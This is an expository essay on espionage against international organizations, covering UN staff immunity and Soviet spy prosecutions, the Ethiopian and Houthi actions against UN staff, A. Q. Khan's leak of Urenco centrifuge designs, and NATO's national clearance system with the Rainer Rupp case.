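China followed the Soviet system only in part. After the People's Republic took over China's seat from Taiwan in 1971, it let Chinese staff hired before then keep their jobs. According to the 1976 article, some of the People's Republic's own recruits had taken career appointments. The best-known recent complaint about a Chinese official concerns an Under-Secretary-General who favoured his country's interests and later said so on television.

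Wu Hongbo headed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. On 26 April 2017, UN security guards stopped Dolkun Isa, a campaigner for China's Uyghur minority, at a forum on indigenous peoples in New York. Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017) notes that he was fully accredited. Wu later told Chinese state television that he had represented China's national interests as a UN official, and mentioned having Isa expelled from the forum. The UNPO's *Former High-Ranking UN Official represented Chinese state interests at UN* (2019) and an article in European Interest both called this a breach of his duties. Isa was vice-president of the UNPO and led the World Uyghur Congress, whose complaint the European Interest article relied on. The two sources were therefore hardly impartial, but both were reporting Wu's own admission.

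As Wu described it, his conduct was steering and did not involve passing on secrets. Nothing in these accounts shows that Beijing told him to remove Isa. An official who puts his country first without being told to arguably complies with the letter of Article 100's ban on taking instructions from governments. But Article 100 also requires staff to avoid actions that might reflect on their position as international officials, and Wu's clearly did. He also clearly failed Hammarskjöld's standard, because he acted on his national loyalty and was proud of it. However, he spoke about it only after leaving the UN, when it had little power to discipline him.

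Two more Chinese diplomats have followed him in the job. The current head, Li Junhua, joined China's foreign ministry in 1985, ran its department for international organizations from 2013 to 2019 and was ambassador to Italy before the UN appointed him in 2022, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2024). He still held the post when the commission, which advises Congress, updated its list in April 2026.

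Such a career does not show that Li takes instructions, and an economic department has good reason to want an experienced diplomat. But the repeated appointment of Chinese nationals to the post is harder to explain. Emma Reilly, a former UN human rights officer and persistent critic of the organization, alleges in *Written evidence submitted by Emma Reilly* to the British Parliament that Beijing selects the department's head directly. Formally, the Secretary-General makes the appointment.

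Other powers have had similar arrangements. A Soviet national always led the department for Security Council affairs, under what Trygve Lie described as a 1946 agreement among the five permanent members. The General Assembly has declared that no post belongs to any one state, but in 1986 its members could not agree on how to apply that principle. A Secretary-General who enforced it would disappoint a permanent member, which could then veto his second term.

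## Prosecution and expulsion of United Nations officials accused of spying

Between 1949 and 1986 the United States prosecuted at least six Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat for spying. No court accepted that any of them was immune, though all six were back in the Soviet Union within about a year of arrest. American judges had little trouble applying the law on immunity, but it has protected staff badly in countries where governments use spying accusations to get rid of inconvenient officials.

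### What immunity covers

Most UN officials have functional immunity, protection from a state's courts that covers only acts done in an official capacity. It comes from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in February 1946. An official whose report offends a minister is safe from a libel suit, but one who runs over a pedestrian on the way to dinner is not. The United Nations (1946) text gives a few people more than this:

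| | Immunity from courts | Immunity from arrest | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most officials | Official acts only | Official acts only | The Secretary-General |
| The Secretary-General and Assistant Secretaries-General | As for diplomats | As for diplomats | The Secretary-General, or the Security Council in his own case |
| Experts on mission, who do a task for the UN without joining its staff | Words and acts in the course of the mission | Yes, during the mission | The Secretary-General |
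| Member states' delegates | Official acts only | Yes, while on duty | Their own government |

An outside expert is safer from arrest than a permanent official, presumably because arresting him would end the mission. Unlike delegates, officials have immunity under the Convention even against their own state, which may be the government most eager to put them on trial.

Waiver is the organization's decision to lift an official's immunity so that a court can proceed. The Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive immunity if, in his own judgment, it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The official has little say, because the immunity exists for the organization's benefit. Tavadian explains that states owe the organization and each other a duty to respect the immunity, so an official normally cannot enforce it in a national court and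 has to rely on the organization to assert it.

Waiver matters only if there is immunity to lift, so someone must first decide whether the act was official. The International Court of Justice addressed this in a 1999 advisory opinion on Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer whom the UN had appointed to report on the independence of judges. Companies in Malaysia sued him for defamation over a magazine interview about the country's courts. The Secretary-General said that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission, but the Malaysian courts did not treat this as conclusive. The International Court advised that he was immune, and that national courts had to presume the Secretary-General's finding was correct and could set it aside only "for the most compelling reasons".

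The opinion did not explain what would count as a compelling reason. It concerned an expert's public remarks, which are very different from espionage, but the reasoning presumably applies to staff as well. Under that reasoning, the Secretary-General makes the initial decision about what his officials' work includes.

### What the host state can do

The Headquarters Agreement of 1947 between the UN and the United States governs the UN's presence in New York. American law generally applies inside the headquarters, but American police need the Secretary-General's consent to enter, and the UN must not let the building become a refuge from arrest. The United States may not make UN officials leave because of their UN work. If officials abuse their right of residence through other activities, the United States can start proceedings to remove them. The Secretary of State must approve the proceedings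 after consulting the Secretary-General, but does not need the Secretary-General's consent.

The agreement also gives full diplomatic immunity to ambassadors at the UN and members of their missions whom the UN, the United States and the member state have all agreed on. A Soviet intelligence officer working at the Soviet mission therefore risked expulsion, while one working in the Secretariat risked prison.

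In the 1980s, travel limits kept Soviet UN staff within 25 miles of Columbus Circle in Manhattan. According to the United Nations study of Article 100, the Secretary-General continued to arrange official travel for all staff, but reluctantly advised them to obey the limits on private trips.

The United States did not join the 1946 Convention until 1970. In the early spy cases, its courts applied the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which used much the same test of whether an act was official. The Congressional Research Service's *Immunities Accorded to Foreign Diplomats, Consular Officers, and Employees of International Organizations* treats the Convention and the Act as part of current law, along with the Headquarters Agreement and the two Vienna Conventions on diplomats and consuls.

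### Gubitchev

Valentin Gubitchev was a Soviet engineer in the office that planned the UN's new headquarters. The FBI arrested him in New York on 4 March 1949 with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, and a grand jury indicted him for espionage and conspiracy. He claimed diplomatic immunity but refused to plead or accept counsel, so the court asked a lawyer to research the claim.

In *United States v. Coplon*, Judge Rifkind (1949) considered and rejected every possible source of immunity for Gubitchev. As a UN employee, Gubitchev was immune only for his official acts, and "unlawful espionage is not a function of the defendant". His rank of Third Secretary in the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave him no immunity because the United States had never received him as a diplomat.

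The Soviet government continued to claim that Gubitchev had diplomatic immunity. In December 1949 its ambassador wrote to the court that Gubitchev had come to work at the UN as a Third Secretary and still held that rank. Gubitchev also had a diplomatic passport and an American diplomatic visa. Judge Ryan (1950), in *United States v. Coplon*, replied that the United States gave such visas as a courtesy to several kinds of people without immunity. The State Department had certified that Gubitchev was not a diplomat, and American courts accept such certificates as final.

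The ambassador's letter was hard to reconcile with the UN oath that Gubitchev had signed. Secondment allowed him to keep a rank at home, but Moscow was asking the court to treat him as its diplomat for the whole time he was supposed to be serving the UN.

A jury convicted Gubitchev and Coplon in March 1950. Ryan sentenced Gubitchev to 15 years, then suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country, as the State and Justice Departments had recommended. An appeals court later overturned Coplon's conviction in that case.

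### Melekh and Egorov

Igor Melekh ran the Russian language section in the UN's conference services. An October 1960 indictment accused him of paying an American to collect information about military installations, accepting a map and photographs from the man, and conspiring to use him as an unregistered Soviet agent. According to TIME's *Espionage*, the installations were in and near Chicago, and Melekh faced up to 25 years in prison.

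Melekh's lawyer claimed immunity under international law in general and Article 105 of the UN Charter, which promises officials the immunities they need to do their jobs independently. He did not argue that any of the alleged acts were UN work. He said that the Secretary-General had asked the Soviet government for Melekh's services, and that it had supplied a diplomat who kept his diplomatic status.

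Judge Herlands (1960), in *United States v. Melekh*, gave the fullest answer on immunity in any of these cases. The drafters at San Francisco deliberately dropped the League Covenant's word "diplomatic" and tied immunity to what the organization needed. The Preparatory Commission then warned that excessive immunity would harm both the UN and the countries granting it. Immunity on these terms would not cover the UN's chief Russian translator for buying maps of military sites, because the UN did not need him to do so.

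Herlands also reasoned that if Melekh were right, any member state could create a diplomat in New York by giving someone a title and sending him to work at the UN, whatever he did there, and the United States would lose its say over which foreign diplomats it received. The proper way for a state to get immunity for one of its people was to put him on its own mission under the Headquarters Agreement. Even a promise of diplomatic status from the Secretary-General would have had no legal effect, because the UN was not a sovereign state.

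Herlands sent the case to Illinois for trial. *United States v. Melekh et al* (2021), a law report on the case, dates a second ruling to 20 March 1961. Within days the government agreed to let Melekh go home, and it dropped the charges after he left in April. Moscow had released two captured American airmen in January, which may have made the decision easier.

In July 1963 a grand jury charged Ivan Egorov, who worked in the UN's personnel office, and his wife, Aleksandra, with conspiring with Soviet military intelligence to pass on defence secrets, an offence that could carry the death penalty. They too relied on a diplomatic passport, although Egorov's American visa described him as a UN employee. In *United States v. Egorov*, Judge Rayfiel (1963) followed Herlands, reasoning that Egorov's personnel duties "did not, of course, contemplate or include" what the indictment described, and that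 his wife's claim depended on his.

Rayfiel ruled on 7 October. Less than a week later the couple were on their way home in exchange for an American student and an American priest whom the Soviet Union had imprisoned.

### Enger, Chernyayev and Zakharov

In May 1978 the FBI arrested three Soviet citizens in New Jersey after they went to collect secrets about anti-submarine warfare from a US Navy officer. The officer had been working with American investigators from the start. Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, who were UN employees, went on trial. The third, Vladimir Zinyakin, belonged to the Soviet mission and had diplomatic immunity, so he went home.

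The Soviet ambassador claimed immunity for Enger and Chernyayev as well, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected the claim in *United States v. Enger* (1978). The men were convicted and each sentenced to 50 years. In April 1979 the United States exchanged them for five imprisoned Soviet dissidents.

The FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a physicist in the Secretariat, on a New York subway platform in August 1986, after he had bought documents from a student who was secretly helping the bureau. A week later the Soviet Union arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, and accused him of spying. Daniloff left the Soviet Union on 29 September. The next day Zakharov pleaded no contest in New York and flew home, about five weeks after his arrest. The Soviet Union also agreed to release Yuri Orlov, a dissident physicist.

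### The 2022 expulsion

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States ordered 12 members of the Russian mission to the UN to leave for alleged espionage. It also said it had begun removing a Russian national who worked for the UN itself and whom it described as an intelligence operative. It did not name the person or announce a prosecution.

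The host state can expel an official without a jury trial or public evidence, and expulsion avoids giving the official's home state a reason to arrest someone to trade. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the accusation was true. The Headquarters Agreement requires the host state to consult the Secretary-General but does not specify how much evidence it must show him.

### Why the courts agreed and the prisoners left

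The judges did not accept that the Soviet officials' spying was an official act, although their government had sent them to spy and in that sense they may well have been acting officially. Functional immunity protects the work of the organization, so whether an act was official depended on the official's UN job. If orders from a home state were enough, the immunity would protect the interference that Article 100 forbids.

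The American cases were easy to decide because the alleged acts were so far from the defendants' duties. A translator's job, for example, does not include paying cash for maps. The courts could therefore compare the indictment with the job and reject the claim of immunity before hearing the evidence. This method works badly if the prosecutor calls ordinary UN work espionage. A food survey, for example, records where people live and which roads are open, and an army might want to know both. In such a case a court needs to examine the acts themselves, and the presumption from the Cumaraswamy opinion becomes important.

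The defendants' lack of immunity also explains why so many of them were exchanged. Washington could only expel a diplomat such as Zinyakin, which gave it little to bargain with, but a UN employee could face 50 years in prison. Moscow badly wanted such employees back because it did not want its officers to think it would abandon them. It held Americans and dissidents whom the United States wanted freed, and could always arrest more. By the time of a trade, the FBI had usually achieved most of what it wanted by breaking up the operation and removing the officer.

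The exchanges probably weakened deterrence. An officer who expects his government to get him out within a year has less to fear from a long sentence, and each trade gave Moscow a reason to think that seizing an American would work again. But it would have been harsh to leave Daniloff or the dissidents in prison to make an example of a spy.

### The organization's own penalties

The UN can discipline an official without waiting for a court. Its penalties range from written censure to dismissal. It can also decline to renew a contract, recover money that the official's misconduct has cost it, or refer a suspected crime to national authorities.

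In a 1980s case, the United Nations applied Article 100 to contacts with governments. A staff member had given colleagues an early, unofficial version of a government's proposal without telling them where it came from. The Secretary-General concluded that he had become a channel for unauthorized communication between a delegation and the Secretariat, and censured him. The Administrative Tribunal upheld the censure, which it described as the mildest penalty available. According to the United Nations study, the Tribunal saw the censure as a warning to others.

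The Tribunal supported tougher measures in two financial cases from the same period. It upheld the dismissal of an official who had sent the UN different tax returns from those he filed with the American authorities, although he said his wife had handled them. It also let the UN recover benefits from a woman whose husband was already receiving them from another UN agency. Both cases involved records that could be compared. A leaked negotiating position may do more harm than a false tax return, but it is much harder to estimate that harm or prove who leaked the position.

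None of these penalties has much force against someone working for his own government. Dismissal sends a seconded spy back to the government that gave him his orders, and non-renewal may bring him home only a few months early. Non-renewal is a far more serious threat to an official such as Vladimir Yakimetz, who broke with his government and wanted to stay at the UN. Referral is weaker still, because in 2007 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report credible allegations of crimes to the accused person's state of nationality. That is sensible for theft or assault, but when a member state has ordered the spying, the report may go to that same state.

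The home state itself goes unpunished. It breaks the promise it made in Article 100 of the Charter when it instructs an official to spy, but the article sets no penalty. The General Assembly can expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member could veto the recommendation. A government whose spy has been caught may be embarrassed, but it can still propose another candidate.

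### Ethiopia and the question of persona non grata

UN officials have immunity largely because some accusations of spying are dishonest. The tribunal for the International Labour Organization and several other agencies recognized the danger of such accusations in 1955, in a dispute over an American loyalty inquiry. Tavadian quotes its reasoning that an organization that helped one government investigate a national for disloyalty would have to do the same for any of its 72 member states.

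On 30 September 2021 Ethiopia declared seven senior UN officials persona non grata and gave them 72 hours to leave, accusing them of meddling in its internal affairs. The government was fighting rebels in the northern region of Tigray, and the UN had warned of famine there. Ethiopia later alleged that UN staff had inflated the number of people in need and helped the rebels. The seven had to leave the country, although Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that he had received no written evidence against any of them.

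The UN holds that a state cannot declare UN staff persona non grata. Under diplomatic law a state can send a foreign diplomat home without giving reasons, because he represents another government and is there only with the host's consent. A UN official represents no government, and the Secretary-General alone decides where he works. A host state with a complaint should send its evidence to the Secretary-General, who can investigate and withdraw the official if the complaint is justified.

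This rule is reasonable in a case like Ethiopia's, where the officials' offence may have been to report hunger that the government wanted to hide. It is harder to accept for a host state that has found a real spy. The state's best evidence may come from an informant or a tapped telephone, and it would have to show this evidence to an organization that employs the spy's compatriots. The American procedure of 2022 was a compromise, since the Headquarters Agreement at least required consultation, but the public saw no more evidence against the Russian than Ethiopia had given Guterres.

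### The Yemen detentions

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, have gone beyond expelling UN staff. They have held some since 2021 and arrested more than a dozen others in June 2024. That month they said they had uncovered an American and Israeli spy network operating under the cover of aid organizations. After an Israeli strike killed the Houthi prime minister in August 2025, they raided UN offices and made more arrests. Their leader accused staff of the World Food Programme and UNICEF of helping Israel carry out the strike, an accusation the UN denied. In December 2025 the Houthis were holding 69 UN staff, by the UN's count, and had sent some of them to a special criminal court. One World Food Programme employee had died in custody in February 2025.

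The Houthis have not published evidence that outsiders could properly check. An intelligence service could have recruited someone on a large aid staff, so the UN cannot rule out every accusation in advance. But mass arrests and televised confessions are a poor way to find out whether an accusation is true. The UN says its staff are being held for their official work, and under the Cumaraswamy opinion a court should presume that this is true.

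The long-term detainees' Yemeni nationality makes little difference in law but matters a great deal in practice. The United Nations study records the organization's view that the 1946 Convention protects local recruits in the same way as international staff, unless they are paid by the hour. But Enger and Chernyayev had a powerful government willing to trade for them. The Yemenis are held by the authorities where they live, so no foreign government has the same reason to bargain for their release.

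The UN has few ways of applying pressure on its own. In the late 1980s it asked governments to let its security officials see detained staff within 24 hours and to explain an arrest within 48. In 1987 the heads of the UN agencies also agreed that, after a clear violation of an official's immunity, they could suspend all but purely humanitarian operations in the country. Guterres went further in February 2025, when he paused all UN work in Saada, the Houthis' home province, after they had detained eight more staff. The pause stopped aid to people who had no part in the arrests, and the Houthis kept detaining UN staff.

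## A. Q. Khan and the Dutch, German and British enrichment programme

The Soviet officials arrested at the UN mostly sought American secrets, because the UN had few of its own. By contrast, Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that three European states founded in 1971, owned technology that could help a country build a nuclear bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took much of it to Pakistan.

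### The Treaty of Almelo

A gas centrifuge is a metal tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant links many centrifuges and can enrich uranium for power stations or, with more stages, for weapons.

The United States had worried about this second use since the 1950s. In *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, Burr describes an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, in force since 1960, to keep centrifuge designs secret.

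The Netherlands, West Germany and the United Kingdom signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), allowed each state to take an equal share in the joint companies and barred each from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A Joint Committee, on which each state had one vote, had to approve any transfer of the technology outside the three countries. All its decisions had to be unanimous.

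National companies did much of the work. According to an extract from David Albright's book published by Simon & Schuster, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) controlled all Dutch centrifuge work and was a partner in Urenco with British and German companies. A British minister told Parliament in 1979 (Hansard) that the British partner helped to pay for the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, while the Dutch and German partners helped to pay for the one at Capenhurst in England. The partners also used each other's designs, and Almelo was preparing to produce a German machine.

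The three states shared security rules, but each enforced them on its own territory. A state that suspected a leak had to inform the Joint Committee, or the partner whose secret it was, "without delay", but only the state where the leak occurred could investigate and prosecute it. A mistake in one country could therefore harm all three, and the other two could do little beyond giving the prosecutors information.

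### How Khan reached the plant

Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory, in May 1972. He had studied in West Berlin and Delft and had just completed a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium. FDO belonged to Werkspoor Amsterdam, which worked under contract for UCN. Khan was never a Urenco employee. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1979), the British MP Tam Dalyell said it was open to question whether FDO or the Dutch security service had vetted Khan.

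It is unclear what clearance Khan received. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, gives two versions. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" material, the lowest of four grades, and FDO gave him secret documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret material, but a security officer had not told the Joint Committee, which had to approve any national of an outside country. The officer later had to retire. In both versions, the partners' control over outsiders failed because nobody asked them about Khan. The published treaty has no clause on outside nationals, so the approval requirement presumably came from security standards the three states agreed separately.

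Better vetting in 1972 might still have cleared him. The British file contains no grounds for believing that he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. However, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he started at FDO, because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his own projects. If that is right, the failure was that nobody used these suspicions to limit what he could see.

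Khan's knowledge of metals also took him to Almelo, where engineers were trying to strengthen the centrifuge components. He had no official clearance for the plant but visited many times with his employers' consent, so the failure was in the plant's entry checks. A British engineer visiting Almelo needed written accreditation from London, and the plant received advance notice of the subjects he could discuss. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, seems to have needed only his employers' approval.

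Khan met few obstacles once he was inside the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed plant with a snack shop in the centrifuge building, which staff without full clearance regularly passed through. Khan's colleagues liked him and did not find it odd that he walked around with a notebook.

### The German designs

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his expertise. Late that year UCN asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days.

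Khan was a convenient translator because he knew both languages and understood the engineering. But a metallurgist advising on components did not need to know the whole design, and translating it gave him a reason to study every page. Compartmentalization therefore failed, as did document control, because FDO let him take papers home, where his wife helped with the translation. Khan later denied that he had sent these papers to Pakistan.

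By then he had already offered to help Bhutto, and his clearance was about two years old. *Part 1* criticizes the Dutch for not reviewing staff whose outlook might have changed after India's test. A review might have led someone to ask why a Pakistani citizen was translating bomb-related designs a few months after the test, even if it had missed his private letter to Islamabad.

Dutch security clearances were meant to protect classified documents, but officials assumed that anyone who held one could also safely see technology useful for making nuclear bombs. In the mid-1970s, they may not have thought of Pakistan as a country that would try to build a bomb.

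Khan was loyal to his home state, so he does not fit the usual pattern of outside-state espionage. A reference from Pakistan would therefore have been useless to Urenco. The German and British partners depended on the Dutch to assess him, much as the Americans had depended on the British to clear Klaus Fuchs.

### The photographer's warning and Khan's departure

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He also said he had received several offers of a free ticket to Pakistan. Colleagues are often the first people able to notice a spy, and a request like this should have reached a security officer the same day.

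It is less clear when Veerman reported it. A Dutch government paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications service, cites a 1979 inquiry that dates his statement to 9 September 1976. The date may be an error, because he reportedly made the statement to the inquiry itself. Either way, Khan had already left, so the statement cannot have led to his removal. Veerman is often credited with warning his superiors earlier, and if he did, they handled the warning badly. He later lost his job and complained to the National Ombudsman that the dismissal was directly connected with the affair. His experience is unlikely to have encouraged other staff to report a colleague.

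FDO took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975 after other security concerns arose. This stopped him from seeing new documents, but it did not recover anything he had already copied, and it probably made him realise he was under suspicion. His employment ended in December. Expatica reports that he left the country early in 1976 with secret blueprints, though according to other accounts he left in 1975. The exit procedure failed because nobody established what he had before he went.

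Khan's access continued after he left. He wrote from Pakistan to former colleagues and contractors, sometimes through intermediaries, to ask for more information. He was also able to travel back to the Netherlands, and he visited a factory that supplied Pakistan with steel tubes.

### Why nobody arrested him

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the mid-1970s and later prime minister, claimed that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go. An intelligence agency might well have wanted to watch Khan to find out whom he worked with. Lubbers was in a position to know, but he made the claim about 30 years later, and it shifted much of the blame from his own government to the United States.

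The British file supports the simpler explanation that the Dutch did not realize how serious the case was until 1979. Dalyell suspected that some of them did know and kept quiet to avoid political embarrassment. When he asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell their partners, Margaret Thatcher answered that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). She would not discuss its findings.

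These explanations are hard to reconcile. If the CIA asked for Khan's release in 1975, somebody in The Hague must have known that he was more than a careless employee, and the Dutch must have discussed him with the United States, which was not a partner, before they told Britain and West Germany. If they merely suspected him, an arrest would have been difficult to justify, because his employers had given him most of the documents themselves. But the treaty required a report even on reasonable suspicion of a leak, and officials who had moved Khan for security reasons arguably had such a suspicion.

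Dalyell argued that without the delay, Britain would have known about Khan and seen sooner why Pakistan was buying high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuges, from a factory in Swindon.

In 1979 the three governments reviewed security, including the use of subcontractors. The Joint Committee concluded that its rules were adequate in principle but that it needed regular reports on compliance. This conclusion was fair, but it was also convenient for the committee, which had failed to notice anything for four years.

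Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation in February 1981. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* reports that they did not seek Khan's arrest because Pakistan would not extradite him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court later overturned the conviction on procedural grounds, which did not establish his innocence. The Dutch never managed to punish him. The criminal file later disappeared, and Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a collection of released documents, includes a 2005 report by the national archives inspectorate on the file's loss.

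### What Pakistan gained

Khan could give Pakistan designs, practical knowledge of how to make the parts, and a list of companies that sold them. Dalyell thought the list might be the most valuable, because Pakistan had little industry of its own and had to buy components abroad. The British file mentions an order for 6,200 steel tubes.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* estimates that the machines in the documents Khan saw could each produce 2 to 5 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment. The uranium for a simple bomb takes very roughly 5,000 units, so 1,000 to 2,500 machines could produce it in a year if they all worked as designed. Pakistan still had to build the machines and make them run reliably, which it would not have learned from blueprints alone. It might eventually have succeeded without Khan, since much centrifuge engineering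 became public, but he gave it tested designs to start from.

A secret Dutch report of July 1979, quoted by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including a newer Dutch model called the 4M. The version that parliament received in 1980 did not mention the 4M. The secret report is more believable about the 4M because its writers had less reason to protect the government's reputation, but it describes what Khan could have learned, which may be more than he passed on.

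Khan later ran a network that sold nuclear know-how to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In Libya, inspectors saw two types of centrifuge equipment that diplomats traced to Urenco's Dutch and German designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

### Sharing the machine without the design

Urenco later let other countries use its centrifuges while keeping their design within a small group. Analysts call this a "black box" arrangement, although the treaties do not use the term. The user receives finished machines, feeds uranium gas into them and collects the enriched product. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges it a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it.

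A 1992 treaty with the United States allowed Urenco to build an American plant, which now operates at Eunice, New Mexico. The treaty text in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994) defines classified information to include information built into the equipment and its parts, so the centrifuge itself has much the same protection as a secret drawing.

The French arrangement separates making centrifuges from using them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Urenco transferred its know-how to a new firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Urenco and the French company Areva received licences to use ETC's machines. The two companies own ETC equally but compete to sell enriched uranium. The 2005 treaty (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007) requires governments to ensure that owning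 shares in ETC does not give anyone access to its secrets. To see those secrets, staff must have a clearance and a need to know, and nationals of countries outside the treaty need the unanimous consent of a committee of the four governments.

A further treaty with the United States, signed in Paris in 2011, covers any later American plants that use ETC machines. The treaty text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) allows the United States to pass on technology from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands only to those three countries, and technology from France only to France. The United States may use the information it receives only for purposes the treaty permits.

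The box is not completely closed. American regulators receive classified information so that they can license a plant, and cleared staff in both France and the United States can see some secrets. Running the machines also produces data about their performance. The Paris treaty has an elaborate procedure for this, mainly to stop new American secrets from reaching Europe:

1. The Europeans write a guide to the data they expect the plant to produce, based on their experience elsewhere.
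2. An American citizen compares the plant's data with the guide before European nationals receive it.
3. If something looks new, the American government holds it back and consults the Europeans.
4. American officials audit a sample of the data each year or at some other regular interval.

The guide must even cover what someone could learn from a broken centrifuge.

This works for a sealed machine because a plant operator can get the enriched uranium it wants without knowing how the rotor is made. The supplier's staff can install the machines and help maintain them. If an operator opens or removes one, inspectors can find it damaged or missing. A thief who stole a centrifuge would still have to take it apart, understand it and reproduce it with very precise manufacturing. It is more doubtful that AI models can be shared this way, because a copied model is ready to run.

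The arrangement still depends on the host government, which has the machines on its territory and could seize them. It would lose its supplier and its partners' trust, but no physical barrier would stop it. France and the United States are also easy test cases, because both already had nuclear weapons and other ways of enriching uranium. Their compliance is weak evidence of what a government that badly wanted its first bomb would do.

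A black box would not have stopped Khan either, because it hides a design only from the people who operate the machines. FDO was helping to develop them, so its engineers had to see inside. For people in that position, the 2005 treaty relies on security clearance, need-to-know rules and the partners' consent for nationals of non-partner countries. When Khan translated the German designs in 1974, people like him already needed the Joint Committee's approval, but nobody had asked for it.

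## Spies in NATO headquarters and the European Commission

Urenco's British and German partners depended on the Dutch to check Abdul Qadeer Khan. Members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the Western military alliance, and the European Union (EU) depend on each other's checks in the same way to protect almost all of the two organizations' secrets. Each member state vets its own nationals, and the other members accept the result. At NATO, this system let in a West German who spied for East Germany and an Estonian who spied for Russia. It also did little to protect the European Commission, the EU's executive, when Hungarian intelligence officers sought informants among its staff.

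### How national clearances work

Every NATO member has a national security authority, an office responsible for protecting NATO secrets in that country and for the security clearances of its nationals. The EU has a parallel system, and in many countries the same office serves both. Both organizations classify secrets by how much harm their disclosure would do.

| Harm from disclosure | NATO level | EU level | Clearance needed? |
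|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave | COSMIC TOP SECRET | EU TOP SECRET | Yes |
| Serious | NATO SECRET | EU SECRET | Yes |
| Some | NATO CONFIDENTIAL | EU CONFIDENTIAL | Yes |
| Slight | NATO RESTRICTED | EU RESTRICTED | No |

When a Portuguese official at the Commission needs to read a SECRET file, the Commission's security office asks the Portuguese authority to vet him, and he fills in a questionnaire about his life. Investigators in Lisbon check police and intelligence records and perhaps his finances. They send back a verdict, normally without the evidence behind it, and the Commission then decides whether to give him access. His colleagues from other countries do not ask to see his file, because their governments and Portugal have agreed to trust each other's verdicts. This arrangement, called mutual recognition, works much like the assurance that the Americans accepted for the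 British scientists in 1943. The alternative would be for each government to open its police and intelligence files to all the others, which none would do.

A cleared official still has to show a need to know, meaning that his job requires the particular document. This requirement works well for a technician who maintains one radio system. It restrains an analyst much less, because he combines information from many places and can plausibly justify reading most of it.

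The organizations' security offices control entry to the buildings, record who has handled the most secret papers and investigate losses. NATO's office also inspects how member states protect NATO documents. Neither office can search a member state's intelligence files or tap an employee's home telephone, so each depends on the employee's home state or Belgium, which hosts both headquarters, for that help. If an office has doubts about an employee, it can withdraw their access and report the doubts to the authority that cleared them.

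### Rainer Rupp

Rainer Rupp, a West German with strong left-wing views, agreed to spy for East Germany while he was a student. King's College London says NATO then offered him a job "by pure chance". He joined the economics staff at its Brussels headquarters in 1977. Economists there estimated what the Soviet bloc could afford to spend on its forces, and Rupp also took turns on duty in the crisis centre. He could therefore read a great deal about the alliance's plans and what it knew of its opponents without breaking any rule.

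At first he carried documents home, photographed them and put them back. He told The Berliner in *The spy who saved the world* that he could always explain having papers in his briefcase, but not a camera. As he rose, he photographed documents in his office instead, shrank the images to tiny dots and gave them to a courier. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, knew him as "Topas" and, by his account, had to hire extra typists and translators to keep up with him.

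Newspapers reported that Rupp and his contacts had passed on more than 10,000 pages. According to The Independent, prosecutors would not confirm the figure but conceded that the information had been "reliable" and "always up to date". East Berlin passed it to Moscow, and the prosecutors thought it had severely disadvantaged West German security. Rupp's admirers say he also made the world safer. In 1983, when some Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack, he reported that NATO was planning no attack. *Deckname Topas* (Eichner and Rehbaum, 2013), a collection of Rupp's own accounts edited by two former Stasi officers, devotes a chapter to that year. He may well have helped to calm Moscow, but he had been handing over defence plans for years before the crisis, and those plans would have helped the Warsaw Pact fight a war that started for some other reason.

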